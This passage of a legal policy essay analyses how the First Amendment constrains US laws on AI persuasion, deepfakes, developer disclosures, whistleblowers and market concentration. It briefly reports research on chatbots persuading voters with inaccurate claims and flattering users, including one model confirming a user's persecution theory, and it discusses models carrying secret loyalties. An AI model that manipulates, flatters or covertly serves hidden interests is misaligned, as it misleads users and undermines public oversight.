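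The order decides less than many headlines suggested. Conway was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", and *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, emphasises that qualifier. The Free Speech Center reports that she also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", which is hard to reconcile with doubting that the output was speech. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her reasoning. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), an advocacy paper, calls that reasoning contrary to both law and logic.

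The argument has since come up in other cases. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and contends that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI. A court could rule for her without accepting Salib's theory, since helping someone commit a crime can be unlawful even when the help consists of words.

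A statute that depends on judges eventually adopting Salib's view would have only one trial judge's hesitation to support it. It is safer to assume that the First Amendment covers model output and to choose a rule that could still be upheld.

### How a court chooses the test

The test for whether a rule is content-based comes mainly from *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). An Arizona town let political signs be larger and stay up longer than signs giving directions to a church service. Although nobody showed that the town disliked the church, the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny because the limits depended on a sign's message, and the town lost. A legislature's good intentions therefore do not make a content-based rule neutral. In 2022 the Court added that a rule is not content-based merely because an official has to read a sign to apply it. It treated the distinction between signs advertising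 something on the same premises and signs advertising something elsewhere as neutral.

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is more directly about persuasion. Drug companies bought pharmacy records showing what each doctor prescribed, and their sales staff used the records to promote expensive brands. Vermont prohibited this use without the doctor's consent but allowed others, such as research. The Court struck the law down. The majority wrote that a state may not burden speech because it finds the speech too persuasive, even where the speaker has commercial motives. It also indicated that a privacy law restricting the records for nearly everyone would have been a different case. A ban on using people's chat histories to personalise political messages would resemble Vermont's law. A rule against using chat histories for any purpose the user has not approved would be easier to defend.

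The latest major ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado prohibited licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them offer acceptance and support. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, sued. The lower courts treated the law as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, and applied rational basis review. Eight justices disagreed. They reasoned that Colorado could not turn speech into conduct by calling it "treatment", and that the law was viewpoint-based, the most suspect kind of content-based rule, because it allowed one view and forbade another.

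SCOTUSblog notes that Justice Gorsuch called the question narrow, and the Court sent the case back to the lower courts instead of ruling on every application of the law. Justices Kagan and Sotomayor joined the majority but thought a content-based law that takes no side would raise a harder question. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that the decision could weaken states' power to regulate medical care, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026). For AI, the passage on labels probably matters most. A state that called a chatbot's advice a "product feature" or an "unsafe capability" would be using the same kind of label as Colorado.

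A state law forbidding developers to offer any model that "manipulates users' political opinions" would be content-based under *Reed* because the word "political" singles out a subject. Deleting the word would not help much. *Reed* also covers some laws that define speech by its function or purpose, and an official could identify manipulation only by judging a message's effect on the listener's mind. The state could instead list techniques, such as flattery or appeals to fear, but the list would also cover most campaign advertising. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* observes that laws about a chatbot's message rarely survive strict scrutiny. A general ban on manipulative political output is therefore *barred* in the United States, although the EU prohibits some manipulative AI systems.

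Courts review content-neutral rules less strictly. Under *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), which upheld a requirement that cable companies carry local television stations, judges applying intermediate scrutiny defer to Congress's reasonable predictions if it had substantial evidence for them. This deference matters for slow harms because the evidence for them will always include a forecast.

### The election deepfake cases

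Courts have already applied these rules to laws about AI and elections. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor denounced the video and in September signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute sued within minutes, according to the institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

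One of the laws, AB 2839, prohibited "materially deceptive" election content that looked authentic and was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's chances or undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such content could sue. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found the law content-based because it applied only to content about candidates, officials and voting. He also found that it was viewpoint-based, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one, and that it favoured some speakers, because candidates and broadcasters could post deceptive material with a disclaimer.

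Mendez accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and pointed to the fake Biden robocalls in 2024 that told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. But the state also had to use the least restrictive means available, and he found that it had not seriously tried anything milder. Fact-checking, public education and existing defamation laws might have been enough. The exception for parody did not save the law because it required a label so large that it could fill the screen, which "would kill the joke". Mendez also held that the statute was too vague.

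His opinion suggests several ways to narrow the law. California could punish only falsehoods that actually interfere with voting or intimidate voters, or only false statements of checkable fact, such as the date of an election. It could also allow only harmed candidates to sue. Each change would make the law easier to defend in court but less useful against diffuse harm. For example, if only candidates with damaged reputations could sue, the law would do nothing for voters who have slowly stopped trusting anything they see.

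The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block deceptive election content. The Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reports that Mendez struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post. California has appealed, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*.

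Hawaii's law came even closer to naming slow political harm. It prohibited people from recklessly distributing deceptive media at the risk of "changing the voting behavior of voters", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). But ordinary campaigning also aims to change how people vote. Judge Shanlyn Park held the law unconstitutional on 30 January 2026. Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reports that another federal judge, Susan Watters, ruled in September for a political action committee accused of breaking a new deepfake law. These rulings are a bad sign for any broader law, because lying about a candidate with AI is easier to restrict than persuading voters with true or debatable claims.

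### Would the evidence be enough?

In theory, a content-based law can survive strict scrutiny if the state proves its case. The standard of proof comes from *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state relied on psychological research, most of which showed a correlation between games and aggression, but the Court required proof that games cause harm. The reported effects were also small. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". One of the state's experts had found effects of about the same size from Bugs Bunny cartoons, which California did not restrict. Because the state had the burden of proof, the uncertainty counted against it.

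Research on AI persuasion is better than this in some respects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, reports three experiments in Britain with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Those outside the control groups then read a message from a model or discussed the statement with a model instructed to persuade them.

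A conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views about 40% further than a 200-word message by the same model, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Training a model specifically to persuade mattered more, increasing its effect by up to 51%. A model combining the most effective methods would shift views by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of such a model's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% under average conditions.

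In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month, Lin and colleagues tested how well models persuaded voters before real elections. Their American experiment involved 2,306 people in the weeks before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while a model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The researchers estimated that the larger shift was roughly four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier presidential elections. Experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles found shifts of around 10 points among opposing voters. Models persuaded people much less when they could not use facts. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

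Anthropic's observational study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) used Claude to sort 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether they could leave users with distorted beliefs, value judgments that were not really theirs, or actions out of line with their own values. The potential was severe in about one in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments, and one in 6,000 for actions. In one type of severe case involving beliefs, Claude enthusiastically confirmed a user's theory of persecution. At the rate for beliefs, a service with a million conversations a day would have about 770 severe cases daily. Users tended to rate conversations with these risks more highly than others. The study used a classifier to infer potential harm from transcripts, and could not follow users to find out whether harm occurred.

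Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2026 that conversations with AI made people almost 20 percentage points more likely to sign real petitions. The effects on behaviour and opinion were not correlated, so the opinion scores in earlier work are a poor guide to behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026), Cheng and colleagues had participants discuss quarrels from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to reconcile. They also trusted the flattering model more.

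Apart from Anthropic's, these studies assigned people to models at random, so they show causation more convincingly than the research in *Brown*. But the political experiments mainly show that models persuade people, and under *Sorrell* persuasion is not a harm that a state may prevent. A stronger effect would only be evidence that the speech is more persuasive. The inaccurate claims are more promising for a drafter, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which concerned a lie about winning the Medal of Honor, the Court held that even a deliberate lie does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false.

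A company would also reuse the Bugs Bunny argument, asking why the state restricts chatbots but not leaflets if a short written message has about 70% of the effect of a conversation. The models in these experiments had instructions to change people's minds. Commercial chatbots usually do not, so the results show that models can persuade people but provide little evidence of how often companies use that ability.

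The evidence is also uneven because a state can point to experiments such as Cheng's and individual histories like that of Garcia's son for harm to one user, but has neither for a slow shift in public opinion. Nobody has measured the effect of millions of people consulting the same few models for ten years, and once nearly everyone uses them there will be no comparison group. A drafter who wanted better evidence could fund a trial in which researchers pay a random group to stop using chatbots for some weeks before an election. Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 presidential vote and found little or no effect on polarisation. A similar result for chatbots would weaken the case for a law.

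A law can survive strict scrutiny without measurements of the harm it addresses. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Court let Florida forbid judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign donations. The state wanted to protect public confidence in its judges, and the majority accepted that documents could not really prove such an interest. Losing that confidence is a diffuse harm to an institution. But the law covered only one kind of request by a small group of people, who could still raise money through a committee and say anything else they liked.

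A drafter could also distinguish *Kohls*. Judge Mendez relied on the public's ability to answer a deepfake with fact-checks, and the plaintiffs' expert recommended community notes and the chatbot Grok. But nobody else sees a private conversation with a chatbot, so nobody else can reply to it. This is probably the best argument for treating chatbots differently from videos and pamphlets. It might help a narrow rule survive a court challenge, but it would not justify letting the state decide which political arguments are manipulative.

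### Rules that could survive

The First Amendment leaves the most room for laws against deception that causes a definite injury. *Chiles* lists fraud and defamation among the few traditional categories in which content-based rules do not automatically get strict scrutiny. A state may punish a company whose chatbot deceives customers to sell them a pension, so a clause that does this is *open*. A state may very likely also punish knowing lies about when or where to vote, or the use of AI to impersonate an election official. A harder case is a developer that presents its model as neutral while secretly instructing it to favour one candidate. The deceived users have lost no money and may not have changed their votes, so the ordinary definition of fraud does not fit. A clause limited to false claims of neutrality in a company's marketing would be *burdened* but worth attempting, because it punishes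 the company for lying about its product and does not restrict which candidates the model's output may favour.

The dispute about speech is clearest when no human writes the messages used for mass persuasion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes a hypothetical man who tells an AI agent to bring down all politicians who want to regulate AI, then leaves it to choose the targets, write thousands of attacks and post them. Because a ban on "autonomous AI electioneering" singles out a topic, courts would apply strict scrutiny if the posts count as his speech or if readers have a right to see them. A ban on operating large numbers of fake accounts, whatever they post about, would be easier to defend, and it would cover the part of the scheme that makes one man look like many people. But the legislature could not justify that ban by saying that he has too much influence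 compared with other people, because the Supreme Court does not accept that as a reason to limit speech.

Legislators can also regulate how a product works. For a chatbot, they could limit unprompted messages that draw users back, rewards at unpredictable intervals, or the length of minors' sessions. A rule is probably content-neutral if an inspector could check compliance without reading what the model wrote, though a company could still argue that the rule burdens speech. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, gave this approach some support in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025). It allowed California to enforce most of a law that restricts personalised "addictive feeds" for minors, since a feed that only reflects users' behaviour may not be expressive. But it blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, because that rule depended on content.

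States have more power to protect minors, but less than many legislators assume. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them and the law burdened adults only incidentally. A state can probably require similar checks before a chatbot produces sexual material. *Paxton* does not clearly extend to age checks for chatbots that are merely persuasive or affectionate, and under *Brown* states have no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter.

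California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which keep up a humanlike relationship with a user over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. They must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

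The reminders compel speech, which raises separate questions. The rule on suicide clearly regulates content, but it covers a narrow, severe harm, and a state could offer much better evidence for it than for a rule about political influence. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take steps to prevent unpredictable rewards. Legislators removed that provision, although it was closer to a design rule than several they kept.

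In 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain behaviour, including putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. Cheng's findings suggest that the problem was real. But a court would have had to decide whether a rule against agreeing with children too readily regulates a product's safety or the opinions it expresses. After *Chiles*, which rejected a law that told counsellors when to affirm clients and when not to try to change them, there is a serious risk that a court would choose the second reading.

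The same ruling suggests legally safer ways to regulate chatbots that act as therapists. Gorsuch noted that licensing laws have traditionally regulated professionals' qualifications, not their opinions. Illinois, which in 2025 prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, can argue that its law concerns who may treat patients. A company would answer that the law burdens free speech because it stops people from hearing advice they want. Gorsuch also had little objection to malpractice suits, because the patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, which leaves room for protected speech. A legislature could therefore make developers liable when their negligence leads a chatbot to encourage a user's suicide. Such a law would help a family like Garcia's, but it would not help a voter whose opinions a chatbot had nudged over ten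 years, because the voter would have no injury to prove.

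## Requiring developers to assess and disclose societal risks

A state that cannot control a model's political output can still try to make its developer disclose societal risks. The current frontier AI statutes rely mainly on disclosure, and a legislature could try to extend them by adding power concentration and disempowerment to the risks that developers must write about. But a law that compels a company to publish something also regulates speech, because the First Amendment protects a right to stay silent.

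### What developers must report now

SB 53 places most of its duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They normally report every three months to California's Office of Emergency Services on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Frontier developers of any size have 15 days to tell the same office about a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but allows 72 hours for incident reports.

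Almost all of these duties cover only catastrophic risk, but a legislature could extend them to harms that develop slowly by adding a sentence to the statute. Whether courts would uphold the change depends on what it would require developers to say.

### The lenient test for facts

*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him for the omission, and the Supreme Court upheld that part of the punishment. It held that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its terms of service. The requirement must be reasonably related to the state's interest, in this case preventing deception, and must not be unjustified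 or unduly burdensome.

Most disclosure laws survive under *Zauderer*. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes two stricter tests. Courts review other rules about commercial speech under *Central Hudson*, a form of intermediate scrutiny that requires a rule to directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. Laws that compel noncommercial speech usually get strict scrutiny, because requiring someone to say something specific dictates the content of their speech. Judges disagree about how much speech other than advertising counts as commercial.

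The Supreme Court narrowed the lenient test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed crisis pregnancy centres, which discourage abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The notice was accurate, but the majority declined to apply the test because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The Court said it was not questioning health and safety warnings long considered permissible.

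Since then, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, the Ninth Circuit has upheld a city's warning about radiation from phones carried in pockets, but courts have rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A compulsory statement that AI reduces human influence would be controversial because experts dispute the forecast and politicians disagree about how to respond.

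A law that requires companies to state opinions is harder to defend than one that requires them to state facts. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington considered a rule that required manufacturers to disclose when they had not found their products to be "DRC conflict free", meaning free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The judges objected that the phrase forced companies to accept moral responsibility for a war. Most of the rule, including the duty to investigate where the minerals came from, stayed in force. A law requiring developers to label their AI models "safe for democracy" would have the same defect as the required phrase.

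### Two California reports that failed

In August and September 2024, the same three Ninth Circuit judges blocked two of California's reporting requirements.

AB 587 required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year. They had to state whether their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism, disinformation and foreign political interference, describe any policies on these, and count the posts they had flagged or removed in each. The trial judge applied *Zauderer*, reasoning that companies only had to describe policies they already had. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) wrote for a unanimous panel that rejected this view, applied strict scrutiny and found that the category reports probably violated the First Amendment.

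The Ninth Circuit enjoined much of California's AB 587 even though the law let a company with no definition of hate speech say that it had none. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (Goldman, 2024) quotes the panel's reasoning that even this answer would reveal the company's "policy opinion about contentious issues". A duty to publish "your policy, if any, on concentration of power" could fail for the same reason.

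X had not appealed the requirement to post its terms of service, so that requirement remained in force, although Goldman thinks it too has serious constitutional defects. The judges also did not decide whether California could require companies to report on changes to those terms, how automated systems enforce them, or how companies handle users' complaints. According to MediaPost's *Court Sides With Musk*, Smith suggested that a company might instead say whether it moderates certain categories without defining them, or release a sample of removed posts without explaining why it removed them.

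The other case was *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which is separate from the 2025 case of the same name about addictive feeds. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required businesses to write an impact assessment for each online service that children were likely to use. They had to consider whether its design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content and whether its algorithms could harm them, and plan how to reduce any risk they found before children used the service. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Smith (2024) again wrote for a unanimous panel and found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. The panel classified the assessments as noncommercial speech because they compelled "subjective opinions" about harms from speech, "disconnected from any economic transaction" (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate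 Design Code*). AEI emphasises the panel's related concern that California was censoring indirectly by making companies decide which content might harm children.

The requirement failed even though businesses had to hand over these assessments only when the attorney general asked for them, so keeping a report out of public view does not make a compelled opinion constitutional. But the panel did not condemn all impact assessments. It contrasted this one with a privacy regulation that requires businesses handling the data of ten million or more consumers to disclose how many requests they receive to delete or correct data. It said a duty to measure and disclose some types of risk might be acceptable, but objected to this Act's focus on children's exposure to disfavoured speech. The panel lifted the trial judge's injunction against other parts of the Act, including limits on collecting children's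 location data, because the judge had not examined them properly. The assessment requirement remains blocked, as Smith (2026) noted in a later appeal, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*.

The same distinction applies to AI assessments. A state that required developers to assess how their chatbots influence voters would be asking about harm from speech, as California did. A requirement to test whether a model sold to a government agency obeys hidden instructions would concern product security and be much easier to defend.

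### Emissions figures and climate forecasts

The closest precedent for requiring reports on societal risk is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a climate disclosure case that a divided Ninth Circuit panel decided on 9 November 2026. It concerned two California laws. SB 253 requires companies with annual revenue above $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 would require companies with revenue above $500 million to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. The emissions law applies to roughly 1,971 companies and the law on risk reports to roughly 2,675, by the court's estimate as given in The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

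The panel allowed California to collect figures on emissions from companies' own operations and from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority treated these figures as commercial speech because they concern a company's own activities and matter to investors, as warning labels matter to shoppers. Companies did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. Under intermediate scrutiny, California could also point to studies finding that mandatory reporting had reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

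The majority applied strict scrutiny to the disclosure of "Scope 3" emissions, which come from suppliers, customers and others outside the company's control, because they involve "diffuse third-party conduct". Companies would have had to collect the data from others or estimate it, and the majority thought the connection to investors' decisions was too remote.

The risk reports required by SB 261 also failed in court. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the law would have required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage, and to make value judgments about how climate change should affect their plans. The majority also noted that California could pursue its environmental aim by regulating emissions directly.

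This makes it harder to require AI developers to report on structural harm. A developer can count its own chips, but the harm in the three-firm scenario depends on what thousands of employers, banks and agencies do with its models, which is diffuse third-party conduct in the panel's sense. A report on how AI will affect democracy would require the same sort of predictions and value judgments as SB 261. A legislature might therefore find it easier to require human review of job applications than to require developers to report on the lack of it.

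*Sanchez* is a preliminary ruling, and the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could still change it. The trial court must also decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the Scope 3 requirement. If not, California could lose the emissions disclosures that the panel approved, so a drafter who combines legally safe and risky reporting requirements in one statute should include a severability clause, which would keep the safe ones in force if a court struck down the others.

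### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

A pending case could change the rules for AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, including its sources, approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect.

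xAI argues that the law compels it to speak. In its view, *Zauderer* should cover only disclosures that prevent deception in advertising, or at most speech that proposes a sale. xAI also relies on a legislative document that mentions bias in training data to argue that the subject is politically controversial.

xAI's second claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that trade secrets can count as property if their owner reasonably expected to keep them confidential. xAI's claim is stronger because AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, before California passed the law. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published general summaries without apparent difficulty. SB 53 is less exposed to this claim because it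 lets developers redact trade secrets.

xAI also contends that the law is too vague, and AB 2013 indeed does not specify how detailed a summary must be.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he found the takings claim too abstract, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare models, and noted that the statute does not mention bias. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than *Zauderer*, which is easier for the state to meet, and thought it too early to say whether the law demands more than necessary. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure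 law* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief in support of a relaxed test for accurate information about commercial products. The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. *Sanchez* probably helps California, since training data is a factual matter within the developer's own operations, but that panel left open whether *Zauderer* applied. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A campaigner it quotes thinks such a ruling unlikely but very costly if it happens.

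### Is SB 53 itself safe?

Supporters of SB 53 can argue that developers only have to describe their own practices. California does not choose their risk thresholds, and some developers had published safety frameworks before any law required them to. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the *X Corp.* panel suggested that a state could require companies to disclose existing policies. SB 53 also concerns the physical safety of a product, and there is little political disagreement that helping terrorists make nerve gas is wrong.

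A company challenging SB 53 would reply that AB 587 was also supposed to concern existing policies. SB 53 goes further than AB 587 in one respect, because a developer that considers catastrophic risk far-fetched must still write a framework about it. The risk assessment summaries it requires contain predictions, like the climate reports in *Sanchez*. SB 53 also penalises materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, so an official may have to judge whether a company's forecast was reasonable.

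Supporters have the stronger argument for most of SB 53. Incident reports and descriptions of tests are facts about the company's own work, and California has a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths. The risk summaries are more vulnerable to challenge, but the law's severability clause would preserve the other provisions if a court struck the summaries down. A similar law on societal risk would have fewer of these advantages. Politicians campaign on how much power one company should have, and much of the answer depends on what other companies do.

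New York's law might face a more favorable court. In 2001, the Second Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New York, applied *Zauderer* to a Vermont law requiring labels about mercury in light bulbs, even though the law's purpose was to reduce pollution, not to prevent deception.

### Possible duties, from safest to riskiest

The table ranks five duties that a state could impose on developers, assuming that the current Ninth Circuit rulings stand.

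| Duty | Example | Closest ruling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report compute and deployment figures | Share of computing power reserved for internal use | *Sanchez*, on companies' own emissions | Open |
| Report incidents | Discovery of hidden instructions in a model sold to an agency | *Sanchez*, on companies' own emissions | Open if the law defines the event |
| Report confidentially to a regulator | Results of tests for secret loyalties | *NetChoice* (2024) | Open for facts, burdened for assessments |
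| Publish the company's own policy | Rules on which staff may use unreleased models | *X Corp.* | Burdened |
| Publish a judgement about effects on democracy | Forecast of the model's influence on elections | *Sanchez*, on climate-risk reports | Barred |

Disclosure requirements are legally safest when they ask for figures from the developer's own records. A company that hosts its model may know how many applications the model ranked for employers, but not how many people the employers then rejected. A state that wants the number of rejections should ask the employers. It should also explain the purpose of the reporting and offer some evidence that reporting serves it. No study comparable to the one on emissions shows that reporting reduces the concentration of AI. A state could more easily defend reporting by citing investors' and customers' interest in knowing how much they depend on one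 supplier.

Incident reports suit power concentration better than gradual disempowerment. Someone can discover a hidden instruction on a particular day, but people may lose their influence over the economy too gradually for anyone to date the loss. A law could define an artificial event that is clear enough to report, such as the first quarter in which a bank approves more than 90% of its loans without human review. However, the bank would have to report it, not the developer.

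A requirement to file a factual report is easier to defend in court if the report is confidential, because confidentiality protects trade secrets and spares the company public embarrassment. After *NetChoice*, a drafter should still ask the company for test results and leave their interpretation to the regulator. Requiring a company to publish a policy is riskier, but the requirement is more likely to survive if the policy must state who may use an unreleased model and who approves exceptions than if it must give the company's views on concentrated power.

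The last duty fails because the state asks each company for the judgement. A government agency could make that judgement instead. Developers and employers would report their own figures, and the agency would add them up, estimate what share of hiring decisions depends on three firms, and publish its opinion on what this means for democracy. The First Amendment does not limit what a government says in its own name, and the *Sanchez* majority mentioned state-produced estimates as a less burdensome alternative to Scope 3 reports. But an agency under a president or governor who benefits from concentrated power might publish a reassuring report, so the law should also require the agency to release the underlying figures as far as trade secret protection allows.

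### Protecting employees who speak

A whistleblower law largely avoids the problem of compelled speech because it only forbids a company from punishing employees who choose to speak, and does not require the company itself to say anything.

SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The RAISE Act leaves employee protection to New York's general labour law, which covers reports of breaches of law and substantial dangers to public health or safety.

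An employee who learned that a chief executive had secret, exclusive access to the company's most capable model might have no legal protection for reporting it. A legislature could protect reports of such access, as well as reports of hidden loyalties in systems sold to the government and of false statements to public agencies about who controls a model. A protected category of "threats to democracy" would be too vague to be much use.

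Trade-secret law is another obstacle. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives employees immunity when they confidentially disclose a secret to the government to report a suspected violation of law. But a plan to concentrate power may be legal. The immunity would then not apply, and a state could not stop the company from suing under the federal statute. Drafters can reduce the problem by making the worst conduct unlawful.

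Whistleblowers are most valuable when a few insiders know something that everyone else needs to know, such as that an AI system has a secret loyalty. They can do much less about gradual disempowerment, because it mostly happens in the open. For example, job applicants would probably not be surprised to learn from a recruiter that nobody reads their applications. If AI companies automate their own research, fewer employees will be in a position to notice a secret loyalty and report it.

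## Limiting concentration, automation and government use of AI

If three companies' models made most hiring decisions, reports and whistleblowers could reveal it, but changing it would require a legislature to limit how large those companies grow, what else they own, or which decisions employers may leave to a model. Such laws regulate ownership, scale and the roles models may fill rather than models' output, and US courts usually uphold them under rational basis review. The main complication is that AI companies also engage in speech, and people connected with them spend heavily on elections.

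### The easiest test

Early in the twentieth century, the Supreme Court struck down many economic laws, such as limits on working hours, for interfering with freedom of contract. It abandoned this approach in the 1930s. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), it upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription, though it admitted the rule might often be needless and wasteful. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), it held that a law can rest on "rational speculation".

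*Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978) is closer to the problem of concentration. After reports that oil companies had favoured their own petrol stations during the 1973 shortage, Maryland banned producers and refiners from running stations. Exxon argued that the law would reduce competition, but the Court replied that doubts about a law's economic wisdom do not make it unconstitutional. A state could similarly bar companies that develop hiring models from owning job boards.

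### When the company also speaks

Publishers have to obey ordinary business law. The Associated Press, a news agency owned by its member newspapers, let members obstruct local rivals' admission and forbade members to sell news to outsiders. When the government sued under the Sherman Act, the agency invoked freedom of the press. *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era* describes two competing views in the case, one centred on the rights of dominant newspapers and the other on readers and smaller papers. In the Supreme Court's *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), Justice Hugo Black wrote that the First Amendment does not protect a combination to keep others from publishing. It did not matter that other news agencies existed. The remedy opened up membership without requiring editors to print anything.

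Courts are more suspicious of a law written for one kind of speaker than of one like the Sherman Act, which applies to every industry. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local television stations, and larger systems had to set aside up to a third of their channels for this. The government defended the requirement as antitrust law for a single industry and asked for rational basis review. The Supreme Court refused in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), because laws that single out part of the press always get some heightened scrutiny. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the requirement did not depend on what anyone broadcast. The Court also noted that a cable operator controls the wire into the home and can silence a competitor "with a mere flick of the switch".

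A newspaper with a local monopoly cannot stop its readers from buying another paper. Most chatbots are like the newspaper, because users can open a rival's app in seconds. A company that owned the only data centres where its rivals could run their models would be more like the cable operator.

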